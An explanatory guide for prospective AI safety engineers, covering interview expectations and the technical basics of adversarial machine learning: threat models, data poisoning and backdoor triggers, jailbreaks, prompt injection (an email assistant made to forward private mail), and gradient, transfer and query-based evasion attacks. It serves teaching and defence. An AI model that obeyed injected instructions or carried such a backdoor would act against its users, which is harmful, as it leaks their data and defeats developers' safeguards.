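# Adversarial robustness and attacks on machine learning models: what an applied safety engineer should be able to explain

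## What do interviews for AI safety jobs ask about attacks on models?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, which opens routes of attack that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can make a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker can also hijack an AI assistant by planting text on a web page that the assistant opens. Attacks on training data go back at least to 2006, when researchers corrupted the training data of a system that generated signatures for computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),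 counts more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now hire engineers to find such attacks and to stop them.

### What the jobs involve

Applied safety work, as employers advertise it, has four main parts. Engineers build safeguards that keep a deployed model from helping people do harm. They red-team, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before someone else does. They monitor real use for signs of abuse, and they write evaluations to test whether the safeguards work. One person often does several of these. The engineer in Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) would work on training Gemini models to behave safely, set up logging and monitoring around them, and be responsible for the data that measures the effect of both.

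Blocking every request is easy, so employers also care about over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Research in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* role includes training a model to avoid dangerous responses without refusing too much. The tester in OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* role measures wrong refusals as well as resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. OpenAI also wants the tester to distinguish a failed benchmark from a real danger by asking how feasible and reliable the attack is and whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

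Candidates should mostly know about attacks on language models. In 2025, Anthropic's job posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness* listed five papers as an overview of the team's topics. Four concern jailbreaks: *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, *Rapid Response*, and *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* The fifth, *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*, is about using models that their developer does not trust. Anthropic added that it conducts all interviews for the role in Python.

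Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is a more security-focused job. Its minimum qualifications include experience jailbreaking models and testing AI agents (models that use tools such as a browser or a code interpreter) for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. Experience in adversarial machine learning itself is only a preferred qualification for this job. Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) has a broader minimum requirement. Candidates must have developed exploits such as prompt injection, training data extraction, or adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker deliberately alters so that a model gets them wrong.

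The *Misuse Red Team* at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with access to new models before their release, also lists sample projects on data poisoning (tampering with training data), covering both attacks and defences, and on programs that attack safeguards automatically. OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* role is for people with four or more years of experience in areas such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. None of these employers mentions mathematical proofs of robustness or membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data), though both are large subjects in the academic literature.

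### What is known of the interviews

A job posting is better evidence of what a team does than of what its interviewers ask. The fullest first-hand account of the questions is a guide on the forum LessWrong by Yong and Joseph, a machine learning researcher and a programme manager at Constellation, a nonprofit that runs AI safety fellowships. They warn that the interviews are "not standardized" and that each organisation, and often each team within it, has its own approach. One employer gives safety a round or two, while another builds the whole process around it.

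The questions in their guide fall into three types. In a research brainstorm, the interviewer poses an open problem, such as how to design an evaluation that detects deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while pursuing another aim). Often there is no correct answer, and the interviewer watches how the candidate breaks the problem down. Strong candidates restate the question, identify what they would need to know first, propose a concrete first step and name what they are unsure of. Weak candidates only recite correct concepts. Questions of research taste ask which problems the candidate thinks are neglected, or what they would work on after joining. The interviewer then pushes back to see whether the candidate can tell a good objection from a poor one on the spot. In a deep dive, the candidate defends a past project and explains what they would now do differently and which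 experiment they would run next.

None of the sample questions in the guide is about attacks on models. Judging from the postings, though, candidates for a jailbreak team will very likely be asked to brainstorm about jailbreaks.

Employers publish the outline of their interview process but little about its content. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes a skills assessment that varies by team, such as a pair-coding interview or a take-home project, typically followed by four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people. The guide has nothing specific to safety roles. UK AISI's *Careers* page lists one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical roles. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may add an in-person work trial. *Careers at Apollo*, from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a take-home task of two to two and a half hours,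 followed by about three one-hour interviews close to the actual work. The company's posting for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* rules out general coding puzzles like those on the practice site LeetCode.

Other employers do use those puzzles. Sapora (2026), in *ML Job Interviews*, describes a search for research jobs in machine learning generally, with three to eight technical interviews per company. These included LeetCode problems, questions on fundamentals, and exercises such as implementing parts of a language model from scratch. In Exponent's *Anthropic Machine Learning Engineer Interview Guide*, a single unnamed candidate recalls debugging a language model's inference code, without AI help, for a safety fellowship.

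Commercial question lists are even weaker evidence. A typical one is CallSphere's *6 AI Safety & Alignment Interview Questions From Anthropic & OpenAI (2026)* (2026). The company calls its questions real but names no candidate or interviewer who supplied them. It also says safety makes up 30 to 40 percent of Anthropic's "hiring signal" without explaining where the number comes from. One of its questions, how to red-team a language model systematically, would be sensible practice even if no interviewer has ever asked it.

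### Model, loss and gradient

Some of Sapora's exercises involve writing a "backward pass", and many of the attacks rely on the same mathematics. A model is a function, usually written $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for the model's many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The output is typically a list of probabilities, over categories for an image classifier or over the next fragment of text (a token) for a language model.

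The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the output is when the right answer is $y$. The standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives $y$. For a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number that can be adjusted. If the slope for a weight is 3, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, by a backward pass through the model, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the data. An attacker who has the weights can run the same backward pass but take the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. For an image, this shows which direction to change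 each pixel to raise the loss.

### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change, and how many attempts or other resources they can use. For example, an attacker might want an AI assistant that reads a person's email to forward private messages. The attacker knows only what any customer knows about the product, can change only the text of an email sent to the victim, and can perhaps send a few dozen before someone notices. For an image classifier, the limit on what the attacker can change is usually a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, which is the largest allowed change to the image under some stated measure of size.

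Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, extract private information from it or, for systems that generate text or images, enable misuse that the owner has tried to prevent. The scheme has no separate category for how much an attacker can spend, although they caution that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

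The number of attempts an attacker can make should be stated separately, because it can reverse a conclusion about whether a model is robust. Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds one time in a hundred, independently of the others. An attacker who tries once will almost always fail, but one who tries a hundred times will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of attempts or of targets, and how many attempts each target received.

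An attacker's knowledge depends mostly on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and so compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Researchers assume white-box access to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical, since they need only the interface that every customer uses. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access to it.

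An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. Vassilev and colleagues class this as white-box, but someone with only a chat window may still know, or guess, that a filter screens the messages. Some filters reject text that is very improbable under a language model, because automated searches for jailbreaks tend to produce gibberish. An attacker who knows about such a filter can restrict the search to text that also looks probable, and researchers have built attacks that do this. Adaptive attacks matter because the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs of the sort that cryptographers can offer. The main evidence for most defences is that they have worked so far, and that evidence is weak if no attacker knew about the defence.

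### Attacks by stage

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into those made during a model's training and those made after its release. It helps to divide the second group into attacks that change what the model does and attacks that extract confidential information from it.

Attacks on a model's training are called poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their content. Poisoned examples are one way to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a trigger the attacker chose, such as a phrase that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model directly, for example by offering a pretrained model whose backdoor survives when another company trains it further.

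Once people are using the model, an attacker works through its inputs. Evasion attacks use adversarial examples, as when researchers got a vision system to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak may exploit a gap in safety training, for instance by making a forbidden request in a language the training barely covered. Prompt injection could make the email assistant described above forward its owner's messages. Other attacks aim to stall a service, for example by planting an instruction to carry out a long task before answering anyone.

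Attacks that steal a model's secrets use ordinary queries. The simplest form of membership inference compares the model's loss on one record with its average loss on the training data. A lower loss suggests that the record was in the training data. Training data extraction recovers the text of the training data. Given the opening of a passage it was trained on, a language model will sometimes complete it with real email addresses or phone numbers. Model extraction copies a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. Researchers have used it to recover one layer of commercial language models and the previously undisclosed width of their internal vectors.

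Jailbreaks and prompt injection are easy to confuse because the wording of the attack can be identical. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in prompt injection a third party is the attacker and the user is usually the victim. Terminology varies. Vassilev and colleagues call the third-party attack "indirect prompt injection" and use "direct prompt injection" for instructions that users type to override the application designer's. Here "prompt injection" on its own always means the third-party kind. It helps a candidate to ask which kind the interviewer means.

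## How is an adversarial example made, and why does it work?

An attacker who can see a classifier's weights makes an adversarial example by searching for a small change to the input that makes the model's loss large. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the change, which is a list with one number for each value in the image. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

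The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and $x+\delta$ must still be a valid image, with every pixel value between black and white. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the problem in this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and pointed out that most earlier attacks solved it approximately. Solving it exactly is usually impractical because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks.

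### The size of the change

The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change $\delta$. Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 brightness levels. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some attacks use $L_0$, which counts the altered pixels, however much each one changed.

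The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a change with an $L_2$ length of about 1.74. An $L_2$ budget of that size would also let the attacker turn one black pixel white, which an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 forbids.

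Carlini and Wagner caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that no norm matches human perception perfectly. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues criticise a paper that reported 70 percent accuracy under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so the attack in that paper must have been too weak.

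The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and lowers $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ instead. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they needed an average $L_2$ change of 0.32 for an untargeted attack and 0.96 for a randomly chosen target label.

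### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step. Over a short enough distance the loss changes almost in a straight line, so

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i,$$

where $g = \nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the input. Under an $L_\infty$ budget each value has its own allowance of $\varepsilon$. The sum is therefore largest when the attacker spends the whole allowance on every value, moving up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

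$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The attack uses only the sign of each slope and needs one backward pass. Under an $L_2$ budget, the best single step is the gradient scaled to length $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25. A maxout network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in those mistakes. They also changed a network's classification of an ImageNet photograph with a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

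### A worked example

FGSM is exact for a linear classifier, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs in CIFAR-sized images. It multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score $z$, and gives "cat" the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. For one photograph of a cat, the score is +0.5, so the classifier correctly predicts "cat" with 62 percent confidence.

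The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes moves the score by only about 0.0003. But all 3,072 push the same way, and together they move it by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

The score falls to −0.46, the probability of "cat" falls to 39 percent, and the classifier outputs "dog". (This assumes no input is so close to black or white that the change would push it out of range.) The smallest successful change of this kind is just over 4/255 per value.

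Now suppose a coin flip decides whether each input moves up or down by 8/255. Most of the effects cancel, so the typical shift in the score is $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255$, or roughly 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the attacker's. Changing this answer would take a random shift of nearly 29 standard deviations.

The factor of 55 is the square root of 3,072, so the attacker's advantage over chance grows with the size of the input. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the factor is more than 500. This is why testing a model on noisy images is a poor measure of its resistance to attack. Training on noise does not help much either. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added, FGSM still caused error rates of 86 to 90 percent.

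### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the slopes change along the way, and the direction that looked best at the original image may be poor a few brightness levels later. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Under $L_\infty$ the projection is simple clipping. Take a value that starts at brightness 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The attacker first picks a random starting point within the budget, say 105. If the slope stays positive, the next steps lead to 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the value moves down again.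 (The name says "descent" because it comes from minimisation. An untargeted attacker climbs.)

The random start matters because the loss has many peaks, and a search that always began at the original image might get stuck on a low one. An attacker can run PGD from several starts and keep the best result.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared the two methods on a small MNIST network that was 98.63 percent accurate on clean digits. With a budget of 0.02, FGSM reduced accuracy to 97.67 percent and PGD to 97.58 percent. With a budget of 0.15, FGSM reduced it to 60.20 percent and PGD to 32.47 percent. The straight-line approximation behind FGSM is good over short distances and gets worse over longer ones. Even the PGD figure may overstate the network's robustness, because Hummel and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.01, so no value could move more than 0.2 within an allowed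 range 0.3 wide.

One-step attacks also make defences look more robust than they are. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Its accuracy was 56.1 percent under the one-step FGSM attack but 45.8 percent under 20 steps of PGD with the same perturbation budget.

Nobody can be sure that PGD has found the highest peak in the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their loss values were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that a much higher, isolated peak could exist. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use other information.

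### The Carlini–Wagner attack

With FGSM and PGD, the attacker fixes a budget and raises the loss as far as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. The $L_2$ version of their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the network's raw score before it converts scores into probabilities. The function $f$ measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit of any other class. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ reaches zero when the two are equal. A larger $\kappa$ requires the network to misclassify the example with more confidence.

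The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, keeping the change small matters more than changing the label, and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found the smallest $c$ that worked by a form of binary search, rerunning the optimisation for each candidate value. To keep every pixel between black and white, they wrote the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised $w$. They then rounded each value to a whole brightness level. Rounding could undo such small changes, so they repaired the result one pixel at a time where needed.

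Using logits was important because a very confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input, so their slopes are close to zero. For one loss based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of $2^{-20}$ at the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single $c$ can suit both. Tiny slopes had also made a defence called defensive distillation look strong. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, largely because the computer rounded the slopes to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried.

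The $L_\infty$ version needs a further modification, because that norm penalises only the largest change. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows, then goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold in stages. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with randomly chosen targets, this always succeeded, with an average budget of 0.013. FGSM succeeded 51 percent of the time and needed 0.029. A method much like PGD, with repeated sign steps but no random start, also always succeeded and needed 0.014, so most of the gain under $L_\infty$ came from taking many steps. The improvements were larger under $L_0$ and $L_2$, where the changes were two to ten times smaller than those of earlier attacks. The $L_2$ attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than its predecessors, though no attack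 took more than a few minutes per image.

Researchers call attacks of this type minimum-norm attacks. They are useful for testing because a single run gives the smallest successful change it found for each image, which is enough to estimate robust accuracy (the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack) at every budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting this whole curve, because one model can be more robust than another at a small budget and less robust at a larger one. The paper also stresses that an attack gives only an upper bound on the true smallest change. If it finds a successful change of size 0.02, there may be one of size 0.01 that it missed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an optimistic estimate.

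All three methods rely on changing inputs by tiny amounts. Text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed this way, so gradient-guided attacks on language models use the gradient to choose which tokens to swap.

### The linear explanation

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues later argued that these examples work because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. In a linear model, many tiny changes add up, as in the cat example. If the weights have average size $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, an attacker who changes each input by $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Before this explanation, a common guess was the opposite, that deep networks are so irregular that they contain scattered pockets of error.

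FGSM's success is evidence for this, since a one-step attack that assumes a straight line should fail on a very irregular function. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a digit classifier's logits as they moved an input further in the FGSM direction. The logits changed in long straight segments, and the classifier gave wrong answers across a broad region. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly between a clean image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

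The linear account also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a maxout network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. An RBF network, which is confident only near examples it has learned, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3 percent of such cases.

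An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had a 91.1 percent error rate on adversarial examples designed against the whole ensemble. If the vulnerability came only from each network's own quirks, averaging the networks should have removed it.

The most direct objection to the linear explanation comes from work on networks whose units are linear on either side of a threshold. These units divide the input space into regions within which the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a clean image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that there are more boundaries in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This rules out the claim that the network is exactly linear between the two images. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network is approximately linear there, because a line with many slight bends can still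 be nearly straight. But the approximation clearly fails when larger perturbations are allowed. Mądry and colleagues even found successful perturbations that pointed against the initial gradient.

The linear account shows how small changes can add up to a wrong answer. It also doesn't explain why training should produce weights that allow this. If weights shrank in proportion to the number of inputs, the attacker's worst-case shift would not grow with the size of the image.

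### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial examples work because images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that do help predict the label. A network trained for accuracy uses these patterns along with obvious features such as ears and tails. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a much smaller change than it takes to remove an ear.

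"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change to the input, so that $\mathbb{E}[\min_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)]$ is positive. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

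Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain anything worth learning. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class at random, changed the image slightly so that the classifier predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and would look mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on only these relabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

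The new network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original data. Since the visible content of the training images had almost nothing to do with their labels, the network must have learned mostly from the adversarial changes.

"Almost" is needed because small changes can carry a little of the visible features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from this leakage. The second version of their experiment deals with this by giving every image of one class the same wrong label, so that all dogs became "cats", for instance, instead of choosing targets at random. A network that learned from the visible features would now call real dogs cats and do worse than chance, but the network got 43.7 percent right. On a reduced version of ImageNet,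 accuracy was 87.9 percent with random targets and 64.4 percent in the second version.

The explanation also accounts for transfer, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns. It suggests that defending a network will probably reduce its accuracy, because the network must ignore patterns that make it more accurate. If adversarial examples came from errors in the network instead, a developer might be able to fix them without that loss.

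Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on them with the target labels learns nothing that helps on real images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each kind is. They repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0 percent accuracy with random targets and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. With examples built not to transfer, which they call adversarial bugs, accuracy fell to 11.3 and 7.8 percent, close to guessing. To sort ordinary PGD examples, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights and checked whether the adversarial change also changed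 the copies' answers. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 3/255, about 40 percent of the successful examples had little effect on the copies and so looked like bugs. With the more usual budget of 8/255, the share was 0.2 percent.

This supports Ilyas and colleagues' explanation at the perturbation budgets that researchers normally use, but it assumes that a weakness shared by several copies reflects a pattern in the data. Copies of one design could share a flaw for other reasons.

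Crawford and colleagues also repeated a 2019 experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images had given a fairly robust classifier. In the replication, a new network trained this way kept 42.2 percent accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0 percent at 8/255, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly against attacks. The new network had apparently still learned non-robust patterns from images made to exclude them.

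Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On tissue slides in nine classes, the network trained on relabelled images was 59.24 percent accurate, against 11 percent for guessing. They used only random targets, so some leakage is possible. On the original tissue images, an ordinary network was 88.55 percent accurate and a robust one 76.08 percent. When the images were damaged by blurring, added noise and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.89 percent and the robust one to 45.78 percent. The faint patterns predict the label well, but mainly for images produced in the same way as the training data.

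Other critics question whether these patterns should be called "features" at all. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that these patterns are shortcuts that help a network trained on labelled examples but not networks trained in other ways. *Natural Jammers* adds that they can mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs, including some that robust networks classify correctly.

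Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, trained face-recognition networks to prefer non-robust features, to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in the training data. The networks were more accurate than those with competing privacy defences, and also easier to fool with adversarial examples. The extra vulnerability is to be expected, because the training method reverses the usual steps for making a network robust. The accuracy is better evidence that patterns people cannot see can support a good classifier.

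### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 fully independent directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates its neighbours. Interference stays small on normal inputs, but an attacker can activate many neighbours of one feature at once, so the small effects add up as they did in the cat example.

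The experiments used toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Conversely, training the networks against attacks reduced superposition.

In a real image classifier, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to break the network's activations into separate features, and took its reconstruction error as a sign of superposition. The error was lower for more robust networks. That fits their theory but does not show that superposition makes real networks vulnerable, and robust training might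 make activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

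## How can an attacker fool a model without seeing inside it?

Many commercial classifiers run on their owner's servers, so an attacker has only black-box access. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on their own model and sends it to the target. If the target returns a probability or confidence score, the attacker can instead use a score-based attack, changing the input and watching how the score moves. A decision-based attack needs only the final label.

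### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a substitute model that does a similar job to the target. They run a white-box method such as PGD on the substitute and send the resulting input to the target, which often makes the same mistake. The attack may need only one query to the target. An attacker without a substitute can train one on the target's outputs, which is also a way to copy a model.

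An adversarial example is more likely to fool the target model if it fools many substitutes at once. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 substitutes to attack Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 12/255. The attack changed the service's top label on 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. This measure of success is generous, because the service usually returns about ten labels and the correct one may only have dropped to second place.

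Targeted attacks transfer less reliably than untargeted ones. Attacks also transfer less reliably when the substitute and the target differ in design or in the source of their training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found transfer depends mainly on the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

### Score-based attacks

An attacker who sees a model's output probabilities can use finite differences to directly estimate the slope of a probability with respect to one input value. They raise the value slightly and query the model, then lower it slightly and query again. The difference between the two probabilities, divided by the distance between the two inputs, is approximately the slope.

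Estimating a gradient one input value at a time takes many queries because each value needs two. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take 122,880. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) quotes a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial image filter. At that price, the attack would cost about $295 for one small image. *QEBA* (2020) gives the size of an ImageNet input as more than 150,000 values, so one gradient would take over 300,000 queries.

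Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost by changing all the values at once. The attacker adds random noise to the whole image and queries the model, then subtracts the same noise and queries again. The difference gives the slope in that one random direction. Averaging over $n$ directions gives an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

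$P$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants, each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The estimate is rough, but PGD only needs a direction that tends to increase $P$. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.2 percent of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries, compared with millions for earlier methods.

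The same approach worked on Google Cloud Vision, which returns scores for only its top few labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one of the published examples took about 20,000 queries, with twice the budget of the laboratory test.

Other score-based attacks do not estimate a gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), the attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set and tries a small step forwards or backwards along it. The code is under 20 lines long.

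*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, each of which moves every colour value up or down by the full budget $\varepsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, choosing the sign at random for each colour channel. It keeps the square if the model's score moves toward a wrong answer and discards it otherwise. Each attempt uses one query, and the squares shrink as the search goes on.

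With a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks needed an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries on three ImageNet networks. They failed on 0.3 percent of images for one network and on none for the other two. The median for the easiest network was one query, so the stripes alone were often enough to fool it. These figures are not directly comparable with the 11,550 above, which is for targeted attacks. Those are harder, and *RobustBlack* (2024) warns that random search may be inefficient for them.

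Square patches of changed pixels suit the networks under attack because these networks process an image through small square windows. A solid square completely fills more of these windows than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, with independent signs, the attack's average number of queries on one network rose from 73 to 401.

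### Decision-based attacks

Suppose the attacker has a photograph that the model labels "cat" and wants the model to give it any other label. They start with an image that the model labels "dog" and blend it with the photograph. A binary search over the blends takes about ten queries to find where the label changes, to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The blend at that point still looks wrong to a person, so the attacker moves along the boundary between the two labels, looking for an image closer to the original photograph.

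The Boundary Attack took small random steps and kept those that brought the image closer to the cat picture while the model still labeled it "dog". It needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. A later method, HopSkipJump, sends the model many slightly altered copies of an image on the boundary. The attacker uses the returned labels to estimate which way the boundary faces, and so which way to move. RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount, some up and some down, then flips the signs of the changes in one rectangular block at a time. After each flip, one query is enough to check whether the new pattern crosses the boundary with a smaller change.

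*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared these methods on an ImageNet network. HopSkipJump took a median of 3,591 queries to reach a median change of 8/255, and RayS took 328.
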